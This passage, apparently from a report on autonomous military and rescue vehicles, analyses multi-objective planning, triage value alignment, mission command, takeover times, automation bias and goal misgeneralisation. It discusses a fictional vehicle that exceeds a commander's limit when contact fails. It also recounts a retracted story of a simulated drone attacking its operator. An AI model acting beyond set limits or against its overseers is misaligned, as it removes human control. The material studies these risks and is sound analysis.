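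Slack brings back part of the problem with weights, because someone has to decide how much concealment to give up for speed. It can also make the choice depend on options the vehicle rejects. If the planner finds a one-hour route with a detection chance of 0.03, B no longer qualifies, and the vehicle switches to C.

### Constraints, and limits that clash

The third method sets limits on all objectives but one and improves the one that is left:

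minimise time(x), subject to detection(x) ≤ δ

With δ = 0.20 the vehicle takes B, and with δ = 0.10 it takes C. The method assumes that nothing can compensate for breaking the limit and that doing better than the limit has no added benefit. With δ = 0.20, a detection chance of 0.21 rules out a route however fast it is, while 0.19 and 0.01 are equally acceptable. These assumptions suit a battery reserve or the edge of a minefield, where the limit has a physical basis. They suit a detection chance less well, because little changes between 0.19 and 0.21.

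Constraints and priority orders can lead to the same choice. Shakerinava and colleagues give the example of a path that can cut through an unsafe region or go around it. A priority order with safety first and a risk limit of zero both send the vehicle around. In the evacuation, however, every route has some risk of detection, so a limit of zero would rule them all out, while under the priority order the vehicle would still take route C.

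Designers must also state whether a limit applies to each trip or to the average over many trips. If the chance of detection may average 0.20, the vehicle can choose its route at random, taking A on one trip in five and B on the rest. This meets the limit exactly and cuts the average time from 28 minutes, when the vehicle always takes B, to 26.4 minutes, but passengers on route A face a 0.40 chance of detection. Shakerinava and colleagues point out that the best policy under constraints of this kind may have to be random. In the problems they analyse, a priority order always has a best policy that is not random.

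Several limits together can rule out every option. Suppose headquarters requires a detection chance of at most 0.20 and a time of at most 29.4 minutes, which is 5 per cent over B's planned 28 minutes. A breaks the first limit and C breaks the second, so only B passes. If a blocked track then adds 7 per cent to B's planned time, B takes 29.96 minutes, 34 seconds over the limit, and no route passes.

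Unless someone has specified in advance which limit can be relaxed, the software can only report that the problem has no solution. If the time limit can be relaxed, the vehicle takes B and arrives 34 seconds late. Relaxing the detection limit would let it take A and arrive almost ten minutes sooner, but with more than twice the risk of detection. The software could instead look for the smallest percentage breach. B exceeds the time limit by 2 per cent, C exceeds it by 53 per cent, and A exceeds the detection limit by 100 per cent, so the software would choose B. But treating 1 per cent of the time limit as equal to 1 per cent of the detection limit is another hidden weight. Who may relax a limit is a question of command authority, and it must be settled before the vehicle loses its communications link.

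The failure at least shows that the plan no longer fits the instructions. A weighted sum would give an operator no warning that anything unusual had happened. At w = 0.45, the vehicle would have taken B before the track was blocked and would take A afterwards, so a two-minute delay would raise its chance of detection from 0.15 to 0.40.

### Priority orders that change with the context

If one fixed order of objectives is too rigid, a designer can vary the order with the situation. The evacuation vehicle might put concealment first on open ground and time first in a wood, where the trees already hide it. In *Multi-Objective Planning with Contextual Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, Rustagi, Anand and Saisubramanian (2025) call each such situation a context and give it its own order of objectives. They also rank the contexts, in case two apply at the same place.

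The software first works out the best policy for each context as if that context applied everywhere. It then combines the policies, using the one for the local context at each place. The combined policy can trap the vehicle in an endless loop. On open ground, putting concealment first may send it back into the wood, where putting time first may send it out onto the open road again.

The software checks whether the vehicle can reach its goal from every possible state. If it can't, the software replans for the lowest-ranked context involved while keeping the policies for higher-ranked contexts fixed. If that isn't enough, it also replans for higher-ranked contexts, adding them one at a time until the vehicle can reach its goal from every state.

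Rustagi and colleagues simulated a warehouse robot, a semi-autonomous taxi and an underwater robot that carries samples past coral. The table gives the percentage of goals reached.

| Method | Underwater robot | Warehouse robot | Taxi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contexts supplied, traps not repaired | 88.4 | 83.0 | 95.2 |
| Contexts supplied, traps repaired | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Contexts learned, traps repaired | 97.2 | 96.4 | 62.8 |

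In the last row, the software had to infer from ten demonstrations by a simulated expert which context applied where. It often got this wrong for the taxi, whose results also varied widely between trials. The learned policies contained no traps by the researchers' definition, but a policy counts as free of traps under that definition if it has any chance of reaching the goal. In an indoor copy of the warehouse, a small wheeled robot completed its delivery with the repair step and failed without it.

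The perfect scores show that the repair works when someone has labelled every place correctly. A military vehicle would often have to recognise the context itself. It would also need to notice when a place's context changed, which the researchers' method does not yet allow for. The researchers acknowledge that experts often choose the contexts and orders by subjective judgement, and that these choices have serious ethical implications.

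### Weighing rescue against rules on the water

In *Multi-Objective Compliance-Integrated Coevolution*, Gonzalez, Paine and colleagues (2026) at Oregon State University and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tried weighted objectives on real boats. They gave each boat three behaviours: rescue swimmers, obey the right-of-way rules, and stay inside an area of 100 by 60 metres. Each behaviour scores every available combination of heading and speed. The software multiplies each score by the behaviour's weight, adds up the weighted scores for each combination, and picks the one with the highest total.

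A neural network controlled the rescue behaviour. The researchers developed it over 30,000 simulated missions, repeatedly keeping the most successful versions and altering them slightly. They compared it with a simple rule that steers a boat towards the middle of the group of swimmers it can sense. The boats were real, but the swimmers were only positions in the software.

In three river trials with eight boats, the learned behaviour reached 36 to 38 of 40 swimmers within five minutes, and the simple rule reached 36 to 40. The boats with the learned behaviour travelled less total distance, but three or four of the eight left the permitted area in each trial, compared with two under the simple rule. According to Gonzalez and colleagues, the rescue behaviour could outweigh the behaviour meant to keep the boats inside the area, and giving the containment behaviour more weight could fix this.

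A higher weight might be enough on a test range. But a weight that holds a boat back from one swimmer near the edge may not hold it back from several, and if the edge marked a minefield, it should be a constraint instead. The researchers made collision avoidance a constraint, using a filter based on the barrier condition that could override the weighted choice to keep the boats at least 13 metres apart. Such a constraint still depends on the vehicle's ability to carry it out. The boats did not collide, but in four of the six runs with eight boats, some came within four metres of each other. River currents that the controller did not model may be part of the reason.

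In two further trials with four boats, a person steered another vessel into their path and deliberately broke the right-of-way rules. Using the learned behaviour, the boats still reached 17 of 20 swimmers in one trial and 18 in the other, compared with 19 in each trial without the obstruction.

The researchers also simulated four rescue boats among eight obstructing boats. They shifted the weight from rescue to the right-of-way rules in steps of 10 percentage points and ran 50 missions at each setting. With the learned behaviour, settings that led to more rescues also led to more near misses. The simple rule involved little trade-off, because by 200 seconds a single setting gave both the most rescues and the fewest near misses.

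A commander can therefore choose the weights by comparing the expected rescues and near misses for each setting, without having to interpret the weights. These figures hold only for traffic like that in the simulation. Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that boats might one day change their weights during a mission, for example to accept more risk when time is running out, but they have not tested this.

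### Objectives that nobody listed

Any ranking reflects what its designers expected. Suppose the opponent withdraws from the area around the town. Detection no longer matters, but a vehicle that ranks avoiding detection first will still take C and spend 25 minutes more than necessary. A designer who anticipated this could add a context for it.

Contexts don't help if the formula leaves out an objective. Suppose displaced families camped along route B overnight, and a military vehicle might draw fire towards them. The vehicle's formula counts only time and detection, so harm to the families has a weight of zero, even where the law would forbid the risk. Priority orders and constraints also cover only what somebody listed. The vehicle can respond only if somebody included harm to bystanders, or if something else prompts it to ask for help.

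Software could instead learn what matters from people's choices. Benavoli and colleagues point out that the usual procedure makes people pick one of two options even when they can't rank them. A medic who finds A and C incomparable may pick A today and C tomorrow, and the software would then treat the medic as irrational. They propose letting people leave options unranked and having the software track its uncertainty about what people want, so that it refers doubtful cases to them. This is sensible, but a vehicle without a communications link can't refer cases to anyone.

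### Matching a medic's values

DARPA's In the Moment programme tries to give software the priorities of a particular trusted person, rather than look for a single correct ranking. So far it has done this mainly for medical triage, where medics decide whom to treat first. DARPA (2022) noted when announcing the programme that two experienced leaders may make different decisions in the same situation, often with no single right answer. Turek (2024), in *DARPA’s In the Moment (ITM) Program*, adds that the programme aims to produce a numerical alignment score, which would indicate how far people should trust an algorithm.

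In *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, McVay, de Visser and colleagues list four attributes on which medics differ. Merit focus is how much a medic favours patients who were not to blame for what happened. Affiliation focus is how much a medic favours patients from their own unit. The other two are concern for personal safety and readiness to search for more casualties instead of staying with those already found.

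Such settings can reverse a decision. In an example from *ALIGN* (2025), a thief and a person who tried to stop him are both injured, the thief more seriously. Without adjustment, the language model treats the thief first, but when instructed to pay close attention to moral desert (what each person deserves), it treats the other person first.

Adams, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Pluralism*, separate judging the options from choosing between them. A language model scores each option on each attribute from 0 to 1. A formula then picks the option whose scores s(x) are closest to the person's profile t:

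minimise ‖s(x) − t‖

Suppose a medic's profile is 0.6 for merit and 0.9 for affiliation. Treating a soldier from the medic's own unit who caused the accident scores 0.1 and 0.9. Treating a blameless soldier from another unit scores 0.9 and 0.3. The distances from the medic's profile are 0.50 and 0.67, so the software chooses the first soldier. Although the profile is the medic's, the designer still has to choose the weights, which can change the result. If squared differences in merit counted three times as heavily, the distances would be 0.87 and 0.79, and the software would choose the second soldier.

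Scoring options separately from choosing among them makes the decision easier to inspect, and there is evidence that a language model's stated ranking is a poor guide to its choices. In *The Authority Expectancy Effect in Multi-Party Conflict* (2026), a Qwen model ranked a hand injury above an ear complaint in a list of ten cases. Given only those two cases, it chose the ear complaint in 199 of 200 runs. Separate scoring may not entirely remove this problem, because Adams and colleagues' model scores all the options together, so an option's score could depend on which others are available. Another risk is objective drift, in which what the model in effect pursues changes without anyone ordering it.

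Measuring people's values has also proved difficult. In *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness*, Cohn, Bixler and colleagues (2025) gave participants hard triage choices to study how much priority they gave to saving the most lives and to patients' later quality of life. They turned each person's answers into a probability distribution, which records both the average and how consistent the person is. Participants then rated the decisions of unnamed decision-makers, without knowing that these were software.

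In a trial with 32 medical personnel, closer alignment did not significantly predict trust for either attribute. The trial used only about 12 questions per attribute, although the researchers' early analyses had suggested 30 to 50. In the next study, they added injury-severity scores to make the choices clearer, and alignment predicted trust for saving lives but not for quality of life. When they rescored the same answers by comparing them with those of a larger group, alignment predicted trust for both. The new scoring may well be better, but it needs to be tested on new data because the researchers developed it after a disappointing result.

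McVay and colleagues report a later experiment with 64 military medical personnel. Alignment predicted trust only weakly, with a correlation of about 0.22, or roughly 5 per cent of the variation in the ratings. When participants had to delegate to either an aligned system or an unadjusted one, they chose the aligned one 85 per cent of the time. Because they had to choose one of the systems, this result doesn't show how often medics would delegate if they could decide for themselves.

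In October 2025, the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) tried the same approach with British medics in simulated mass-casualty scenes. Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield* gives no results yet. DARPA (2023) had planned to devote the programme's second phase to mass-casualty triage, but Kitware, which builds the software, reports in *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026) that the second phase applies the methods to cybersecurity. DARPA now aims for people to delegate 85 per cent of decisions, up from 60 per cent.

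Delegating more decisions to software is useful only if those decisions are good. People may trust software that reflects their values even when those values are mistaken. *American public opinion on artificial intelligence in healthcare* also records concerns that triage algorithms could learn from biased data, perform badly in unprecedented situations, and leave it unclear who is morally responsible for a death.

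The law also limits how far a medic's personal values can determine who is treated first. Under the First Geneva Convention, only urgent medical reasons justify treating one wounded soldier before another, whichever side they belong to. A medic's preference for his own unit therefore can't justify treating a lightly wounded comrade before a badly wounded enemy. The British trial included questions about affiliation only where the injuries were comparable. Software could follow the same rule by using a priority order with slack, ranking patients by medical urgency first and using the medic's profile only to choose between those whose needs are about equal.

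## Commander's intent, delegated authority and human takeover

Armed forces already use mission command to settle who may relax a limit. A commander states the purpose of a mission, the limits on how subordinates may carry it out, and how much risk is acceptable. The subordinates choose the method and change it when circumstances change. For example, an officer may be ordered to hold a bridge so that refugees can cross a river. If shellfire destroys the bridge, the officer can look for another crossing because the order stated its purpose.

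Mission command began in the Prussian army about 150 years ago and is now NATO's command philosophy, although Western forces apply it differently. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) ask whether a machine can take the subordinate's place.

### Which principles carry over to machines

They identified six principles that recur in the doctrine of NATO and five English-speaking countries. The table shows whether they think each principle applies to machines, alongside the view that the security analyst Robert Bunker published in 2020.

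| Principle | Bunker | Hepworth and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual trust | No | No |
| Shared understanding | Yes and no | Yes, as functional confidence |
| Commander's intent | Yes and no | Yes |
| Mission orders (what to achieve, not how) | Yes and no | Yes |
| Disciplined initiative (acting unasked, within the intent) | Yes and no | Yes, within set bounds |
| Risk acceptance | Yes | Yes |

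Both reject the idea of mutual trust because a machine cannot trust a commander, though the commander can have confidence in it. According to the Association of the United States Army (AUSA), Bunker also objects more broadly that mission command was designed solely for humans, and that machines have no morals or emotions.

The four changes to "yes" rest on a research review and a fictional story, not on trials with a machine. The change for shared understanding is especially doubtful. Hepworth and colleagues argue that a machine can hold a working model of the mission, its constraints and the commander's intent, but they acknowledge that researchers have measured shared understanding only from the human side and have not defined it for the machine.

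Software can calculate a risk and choose an action accordingly, provided that its probabilities are calibrated. But a commander who accepts a risk also answers for the result, which software cannot do.

### A fictional evacuation

In a story about a hypothetical uncrewed ground vehicle, a soldier is unconscious after an attack and needs surgery, but anti-aircraft threats rule out evacuation by air. The commander turns to the vehicle, which generates three possible routes. One is fast but exposed, one runs partly under trees on a track that debris may block, and one is well hidden but steep and slow.

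The commander chooses the route under the trees and gives a spoken order that puts concealment before speed. The vehicle must report immediately if its exposure to detection rises above the normal limit. If leaving the planned route adds more than 5 per cent to the expected travel time, it must notify the commander and recommend what to do. The vehicle repeats the main points back, as a human subordinate would.

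On the way, the vehicle raises more dust than expected and slows down to stay hidden. This adds 2 to 3 per cent to the journey, so the vehicle makes the change itself and informs the commander, who agrees. Then a fallen tree blocks the track. The detour that keeps the vehicle hidden adds 7 per cent. The vehicle sends a message about the detour, but it fails to get through. The vehicle sends another, reporting a communications dead zone, and takes the detour without waiting. The commander receives the news while the vehicle is partway round, and approves. The soldier reaches the field hospital.

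The 5 per cent limit has two meanings in the story. In the commander's order, it triggers a report. The vehicle tried to report, and the order did not require it to wait for an answer. But Hepworth and colleagues later describe the detour as originally unapproved, which makes the figure a limit on what the vehicle may do without approval. The commander never specified what the vehicle should do if a report failed, and the vehicle's software filled that gap by giving it more freedom.

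The successful ending is not evidence that this was the right rule. The commander might have known about mines beside the detour, for example. The breach was also small, about 34 seconds on the 28-minute route in the earlier example of conflicting limits, but the vehicle's reasoning did not depend on its size. The vehicle went ahead because the purpose was clear and the commander could not be reached, and the same reasoning could justify a 70 per cent detour if there were no shorter one.

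### Whether losing contact should widen or narrow authority

The case for letting a vehicle do more by itself is strongest when waiting is dangerous and the action is easy to reverse. *Commander's Intent for Machines* (Corbett, 2025) describes a hypothetical mission in which jamming cuts reconnaissance drones off from their operators soon after launch. The drones fall back on key tasks set by people before launch, search their assigned areas in order, and then fly back towards their operators until they can report, so jamming alone does not end the mission. Corbett considers such non-lethal missions less of a problem than lethal force without explicit human approval, although he acknowledges that the drones' reports would probably lead other units to attack.

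Corbett's drones gain no new authority when the link fails, because a person has already assigned the tasks, but the evacuation vehicle overrides a limit. Its commander could have prevented this by adding one sentence, such as "If you cannot reach me, accept a detour of up to 15 per cent." The vehicle would still have gone round the tree, but within a limit that a person had chosen.

The opposite rule is that a machine should have less authority when it loses contact, because some actions are acceptable only if a person can check them, and nobody can do that without the link.

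If a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform lost communications, the 2012 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 explicitly barred it from selecting and engaging targets that an authorised operator had not already selected. The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), drops that rule. It requires more generally that a weapon unable to complete an engagement within the intended time, area and other constraints must end it or get further input from an operator. The directive does not cover unarmed platforms, so it would not apply to an unarmed evacuation vehicle.

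Civil shipping may also adopt a rule that narrows what a navigation system can do on its own. *Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025) describes a draft code from the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency. A ship outside its operating envelope would have to enter a predefined fallback and notify its operator, and its navigation system could not change the voyage plan without approval. This approach is better suited to a cargo ship that can safely hold its position than to a vehicle with a dying passenger.

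One way to compare such cases is to let c be the harm of waiting, p the chance that the absent commander would have forbidden the action, and h the harm of taking it in that case. Going ahead is better if

c > p × h

For the detour, c is large and p is probably small. For an attack on something no person has selected, h may include the deaths of civilians, so even a small p can justify a long delay. But the vehicle has to estimate p without the information the commander has, so the table lists suggested defaults that a commander could set in advance.

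| Action | Authority after losing contact | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Slowing down or avoiding an obstacle | Unchanged | It depends on the vehicle's own sensors, which may still work |
| Taking a longer route | Wider, up to a second limit | Waiting may cost a life, and the vehicle can often turn back |
| Choosing another destination | Only those the commander listed | The commander may know that a hospital is full or has moved |
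| Using force against a target no person has selected | None | Nobody can reverse a death |

Vehicles also need a rule for when conditions improve. Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher writing for the Modern War Institute, argues that a weapon should lose permissions immediately when the evidence for them fails, but regain them slowly. Otherwise, an opponent could use brief gaps in jamming to control when the weapon may act. He proposes that designers list the evidence each kind of action requires, and require lasting evidence, independent confirmation or fresh human input before restoring a permission. The restored permission would be valid only while that evidence remained current. Testers would try to make the system regain permissions too early.

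Oktenli argues that a jammed system should lose only the permissions that depend on the failed evidence, so it could still navigate, observe, relay messages or return. An opponent might create a safe area by jamming continuously, but Oktenli replies that keeping full authority does not defeat the jamming.

This works well for weapons, but slow recovery has a drawback for other vehicles. If the search boat needs 60 seconds of undisturbed position data before it may re-enter a narrow channel, an opponent can keep it out indefinitely by jamming the signal for one second in every minute. A shorter recovery period makes this harder but gives the boat less time to detect a deception, so the right length depends on whether a mistaken entry is worse than a long delay.

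### Meaningful human control and meaningful human command

Behind these rules is a dispute about what role people should keep. Supporters of meaningful human control want a person to be able to understand and affect what a machine does. From earlier surveys of the term, Hepworth and colleagues take four common elements:

- Operators have enough training and information to make sound decisions.
- They have the means to intervene, and enough time to understand the situation first.
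- The system is well tested, predictable and reliable.
- Somebody is accountable at every stage, from design to retirement.

INSS's *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, from the US National Defense University, argues that people at every level must be able to redirect or stop current systems because these systems cannot accurately interpret intent or judge the moral weight of consequences. If that is right, a commander who delegates by intent is relying on the system to interpret that intent, which it cannot do accurately.

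Hepworth and colleagues propose replacing control with meaningful human command, in which a person sets the intent and the limits, and the machine chooses how to act within an envelope that engineers have tested and certified. They argue that constant supervision needs a communications link that an opponent can attack, and that it gives up the speed that armed forces want from autonomy. Constant supervision also fits badly with military practice, in which commanders remain responsible for subordinates they cannot watch.

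This criticism applies best to a strict form of control. None of the four elements requires a person to steer, and Hepworth and colleagues accept this. Their proposal also includes training, testing and accountability. The main disagreement is over the second element, whether someone must be able to intervene while the machine is acting. Limits set in advance may adequately replace that ability when a vehicle is driving wounded people through a dead zone, but they are a weaker substitute when whether an action is lawful depends on facts that can change within minutes.

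The term "meaningful human command" comes from a 2023 paper by Kate Devitt. She proposed advance control directives, which are bounded instructions for a range of scenarios, modelled on the directives patients write in case they later cannot speak for themselves. This version answers the control side's objection more directly because the machine has less intent to interpret, but it covers only situations somebody foresaw.

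Accountability is harder to transfer. Hepworth and colleagues argue that responsibility never disappears, because a machine's deployment always results from a chain of human decisions. When a human subordinate misreads a commander's intent, both can answer for their part. But if a machine misreads it, the commander may have given a reasonable order and the designers may have met their specification, so possibly no one in the chain is clearly at fault.

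Governments have not agreed on rules for human control of autonomous weapons. In November 2026, the International Committee of the Red Cross urged states to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force (*Autonomous weapons*, 2026). A UN conference that month did not agree on a mandate for a treaty because the United States and Russia opposed it, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The UN's expert group now uses the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

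### How long a takeover takes

The ability to intervene is useful only if a person can take over in time. An operator who receives an alert has to stop other work and find out where the vehicle is, which mode it is in, what is around it, what has gone wrong and what the vehicle has already tried. Someone who had been steering all along would already know most of this. The operator then has to predict what will happen next, choose an action and carry it out.

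Most measurements of takeover time come from cars. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles on drivers who take over from automation. It defines takeover time as the interval between the request to take over and the driver's first conscious steering or braking. It also summarises an earlier analysis of 520 cases, which found an average of 2.72 seconds, though the averages in individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

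Even within one experiment, the average takeover time for young drivers with no other task rose from 2.58 seconds in light traffic to 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic. Some drivers respond much more slowly than average, so a system that allows only the average time will give many drivers too little time. Allowing far too much time can also make the outcome worse, partly because drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm.

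Better alerts might help. *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders in SAE Level 3* (2026) compared a sound alone with two combinations of sound and smell. Drivers took an average of 3.78 seconds to respond to the sound alone, 3.18 seconds when the smell came with the sound, and 2.12 seconds when the smell came three seconds before it. The groups had only 9, 11 and 6 people, the uncertainty ranges overlapped, and each group faced a different scenario. The experiment therefore does not establish that the smell made the difference.

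Remote operators of vessels seem to need much longer to take over. Christensen and colleagues cite initial experiments on highly automated inland vessels, which suggest that takeover takes more than 20 seconds even in simplified scenarios. Surveys about merchant ships suggest that responding and regaining awareness can take minutes, including the walk to the controls. In a controlled study, operators did worse when they supervised three vessels instead of one, and the outcome also depended on whether they had 20 or 60 seconds to respond.

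At 15 metres per second, a boat travels about 41 metres in 2.72 seconds, 300 metres in 20 seconds and 900 metres in a minute. The boat in the braking example had to start its automatic stop 120 metres from the minefield. An operator who needs 20 seconds to respond would have to receive the alert at least 300 metres before that point. A person therefore cannot replace the automatic backup, but can decide what the boat should do once the backup has made it safe.

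Drivers' takeover times also measure only the time to the first deliberate input, which may come before the driver fully understands the situation. A remote operator may touch the controls quickly and still misjudge the situation, particularly if the video is delayed or the vehicle's reported position is wrong.

When one operator supervises several vehicles, an alarm from one may have to wait while the operator handles another. The ground vehicle in the earlier false-alarm example raised about 40 alarms an hour. If each took 20 seconds to handle, four such vehicles would occupy the operator for about 53 minutes of every hour. The waits could be longer if jamming affected all four vehicles at once, because their alarms could then arrive together.

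### How approval becomes routine

Operators may also fail to check a machine's recommendations even when they have time. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when there is reason to doubt it. If each check takes 30 seconds and 1 in 10 recommendations is wrong, an operator finds an error after about five minutes of checking. If 1 in 100 is wrong, finding one takes about 50 minutes and nearly all the checks seem unnecessary, so an operator under pressure has a good reason to start approving recommendations without checking them.

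*From Reliability to Fit* (Pfaff, 2026) describes how this can get worse as software improves. People who only monitor a display may become less attentive and lose skills they no longer practise. Pfaff draws on work by John Zerilli and colleagues, who argue that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because unreliable systems keep people alert.

Whether that is true depends on how fast each effect grows. If e is the share of recommendations that are wrong and k is the share of wrong ones that the operator catches, the share of all recommendations that are wrong and still get through is

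e(1 − k)

The figures in this table are invented to show how the two effects combine.

| Software | Wrong (e) | Caught (k) | Wrong and approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Often wrong | 10% | 80% | 2.0% |
| More reliable | 3% | 10% | 2.7% |
| Very reliable | 1% | 10% | 0.9% |
| The same software, deceived by an opponent | 10% | 10% | 9.0% |

Here, an improvement from 10 to 3 per cent makes the result slightly worse, but a further improvement to 1 per cent makes it better than at the start. So greater reliability is not always more dangerous. The main concern in war is the last row, where an opponent finds a way to mislead the software while its operators still have the habits they formed when it was almost always right.

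Pfaff's article is a commentary and does not measure how often military operators approve bad recommendations. Witnesses raised the concern at a congressional hearing in September 2026, warning that human approval may not ensure control over AI-enabled decisions, according to Oliverio (2026) in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*.

Designers could insert known errors into the stream of recommendations and measure how many the operators catch, as airport security does with images of fake weapons in luggage. This would estimate k directly and help keep operators alert. In a real operation, though, the software would have to withdraw each planted error before anyone acted on it.

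### Failures between two decision loops

Late takeovers and routine approval are failures in the exchange between a person and a machine, so testing the person or the machine alone may not reveal them. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) proposes a way to look for such failures during design. It treats the person and the machine as each following a loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. The two loops may run at very different speeds.

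The analyst first draws both sets of activities side by side and marks every point where one side passes something to the other. At each point, the analyst goes through a general list of possible failures and makes each one specific to the system. Finally, the analyst traces the causes of each failure back through the diagram and its effects forward.

For information passing from the machine to the person, the questions include how often the output is acceptable, whether errors follow a pattern, and whether the same input always gives the same output. They also include whether a small change in input produces a large change in output, whether the machine reports its confidence, and whether its performance declines gradually at the edge of its operating envelope. A separate question is whether the person uses the output as the designer intended.

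Larwood and colleagues illustrate the method with an invented air traffic system in which software recommends a new landing order after an aircraft asks to land unexpectedly. They take one possible failure, that the controller can't understand the recommendation in time, and trace it forward to its outcomes and back to its possible causes. The controller may learn to ignore the software, which the researchers call disuse, or may accept its advice without understanding it, which they call misuse. The possible causes are data from the edge of the operating envelope and a recommended order that keeps changing in response to small changes in the data.

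These causes need different remedies. A warning at the edge of the envelope may help with the first, and damping the software's response to small changes may help with the second. To catch misuse and disuse, the researchers suggest monitoring operators for unusual patterns of acceptance. They do not report a trial of whether the method helps analysts find more faults, and the method does not estimate how likely each failure is.

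In the fictional evacuation, the method would examine both the vehicle's message and the commander's reply. Asking what happens if the message fails shows which instruction is missing from the order. Asking the same about the reply shows that the commander also had not told the vehicle whether to turn back if a refusal reached it partway round the detour, even if turning back would take longer than going on. The approval arrived when the vehicle was already at that stage, and a refusal would have arrived no sooner.

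## Learned policies and language models in unfamiliar situations

Delegating by intent works only if the machine pursues what the commander meant. People can look for a wrong objective in a hand-written policy by reading its rules. A learned policy consists of numbers that a training algorithm has adjusted, so engineers mostly infer its objective from its behaviour, and the same behaviour can fit several objectives.

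### When training fits more than one objective

Suppose engineers train the search boat by reinforcement learning in a simulator, giving it one point for each mission in which it reaches the life raft. The simulator has wind but no current, so every raft drifts to the downwind edge of the search area. "Go to the raft" and "go to the downwind edge" therefore earn the same reward. At sea, a current carries a raft upwind. A boat that has learned to go downwind still steers skilfully around rocks and other vessels, but it goes to the downwind edge and misses the raft.

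Researchers call this failure goal misgeneralisation. The boat's skills carry over to the new conditions, but the objective it learned is not the one its designers intended. The reward was correct, because the boat received it only for reaching rafts.

If a fraction q of the training missions has a current that separates the two objectives, a boat that always goes downwind earns an average reward of

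1 − q

per mission, while one that always goes to the raft earns 1. When q is 0, nothing in the training favours the intended objective. When q is 0.01, going downwind still earns 0.99, so training corrects the mistake only weakly. The unintended objective may also be easier to learn, because the wind direction is a single number from an instrument, whereas finding a raft means interpreting camera images.

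In the standard demonstration, described in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained software to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character has to get past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the character often avoided the obstacles but went past the coin to the end of the level. Placing the coin at random in a small share of the training levels made this much less common.

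The best-known military story of this kind did not happen. In May 2023 Tucker Hamilton, a US Air Force colonel, told a conference about a simulated drone that earned points for destroying air-defence sites and attacked its own operator for vetoing some of the strikes. He later said he had misspoken and that the story was a thought experiment. The drone's fault also differs from that of the search boat, which has a correct reward. The drone's reward left out something important, and correcting it would help.

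A boat heading for the wrong edge may not set off an alarm, because its camera images look familiar, the wind is normal, and the boat is moving as its software predicted. Run-time assurance could keep it off the rocks but would not send it to the raft. Engineers can vary the training conditions so that different objectives produce different results, but they first have to think of the other objective the policy might learn. They can also train several policies and look for situations in which the policies choose different actions, but all of them may have learned the same easy rule.

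Learned policies have a further weakness in conditions far from their training, because a policy returns a rudder command for every input, including inputs for which its training provided no guidance. *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI* (Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr, 2026) illustrates this with a curve fitted to eleven data points. The curve follows the true relationship well where the points are close together. In a wide gap between two points it can be far off, but its formula still returns a value there.

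### Language models as mission planners

Language models could help robots handle unexpected situations because their training text covers far more situations than a robot's designers can simulate. In symbolic goal reasoning, people must define the events and goals in advance. A language model can infer from the words "blocked bridge" that cars, barriers and debris matter, even if no programmer listed them for that mission.

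*Air-Ground Collaboration for Language-Specified Missions in Unknown Environments* (Cladera, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2025) describes a drone and a ground vehicle that work as a team, built by researchers at the University of Pennsylvania and the US Army Research Laboratory. An operator gives the mission in ordinary language, and OpenAI's GPT-4o turns it into a list of things to look for. The robots search for these and build a map of places, objects and passable routes. The model receives the map as text and proposes a few actions, such as driving to the bridge and mapping the area around it. A separate program rejects any action that is malformed or impossible according to the map, and returns the reason to the model. The vehicle then acts, and the model plans again from the updated map.

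In some missions, the instruction itself was wrong. An operator sent the vehicle to inspect a black car at the end of a driveway, but the car was at the beginning. The planner recognized the mistake and found the car in both runs.

| Mission | Map available at the start | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Check for activity near red houses (a 1.2-kilometre trip) | Partial, from satellite images | 1 of 3 |
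| Four shorter inspections and searches | Partial, from satellite images | 8 of 8 |
| Assess a chemical spill, without the drone | Full, from satellite images | 3 of 3 |
| Assess a chemical spill, with the drone | None, but the drone supplied one | 5 of 6 |
| Assess a chemical spill, without the drone | None | 0 of 3 |

The drone clearly helped, since the ground vehicle never found the spill without a map. But there were too few runs to establish how reliable the team is. A system that succeeds only half the time would still have about a one-in-nine chance of succeeding in at least five of six runs.

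In one failure near the red houses, wind-blown leaves confused the laser scanner, and the vehicle lost track of its position. In the other, the vehicle lost contact with the remote computer running its language model and could no longer plan. Neither failure came from misunderstanding the mission. Jamming would also stop a military vehicle from planning if its language model ran remotely.

A smaller model on board would remove that dependence. In *Distilling On-device Language Models for Robot Planning with Minimal Human Intervention*, Ravichandran, Hounie and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o's plans for invented tasks to train a small model that fits on a robot. The small model's performance rose from between 10 and 20 per cent of GPT-4o's to more than 93 per cent, and they also ran it on ground and aerial robots. Training of this kind can also pass on the larger model's mistakes.

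Cladera and colleagues also demonstrated the whole team in two longer missions at an office park, where it looked for construction work and for people. Each mission lasted 35 to 40 minutes, and the operator sent about 20 messages. A person had to drive for 7 to 10 per cent of the time, mainly because the vehicle failed to detect kerbs, potholes and puddles, or met moving buses and trucks. The program that checks the plans could not prevent this because it relied on the same map. The missions were civilian-style tasks with no opponent. They show that a language model can turn a loosely worded request into a workable search, but not that a vehicle could do this for long without human help.

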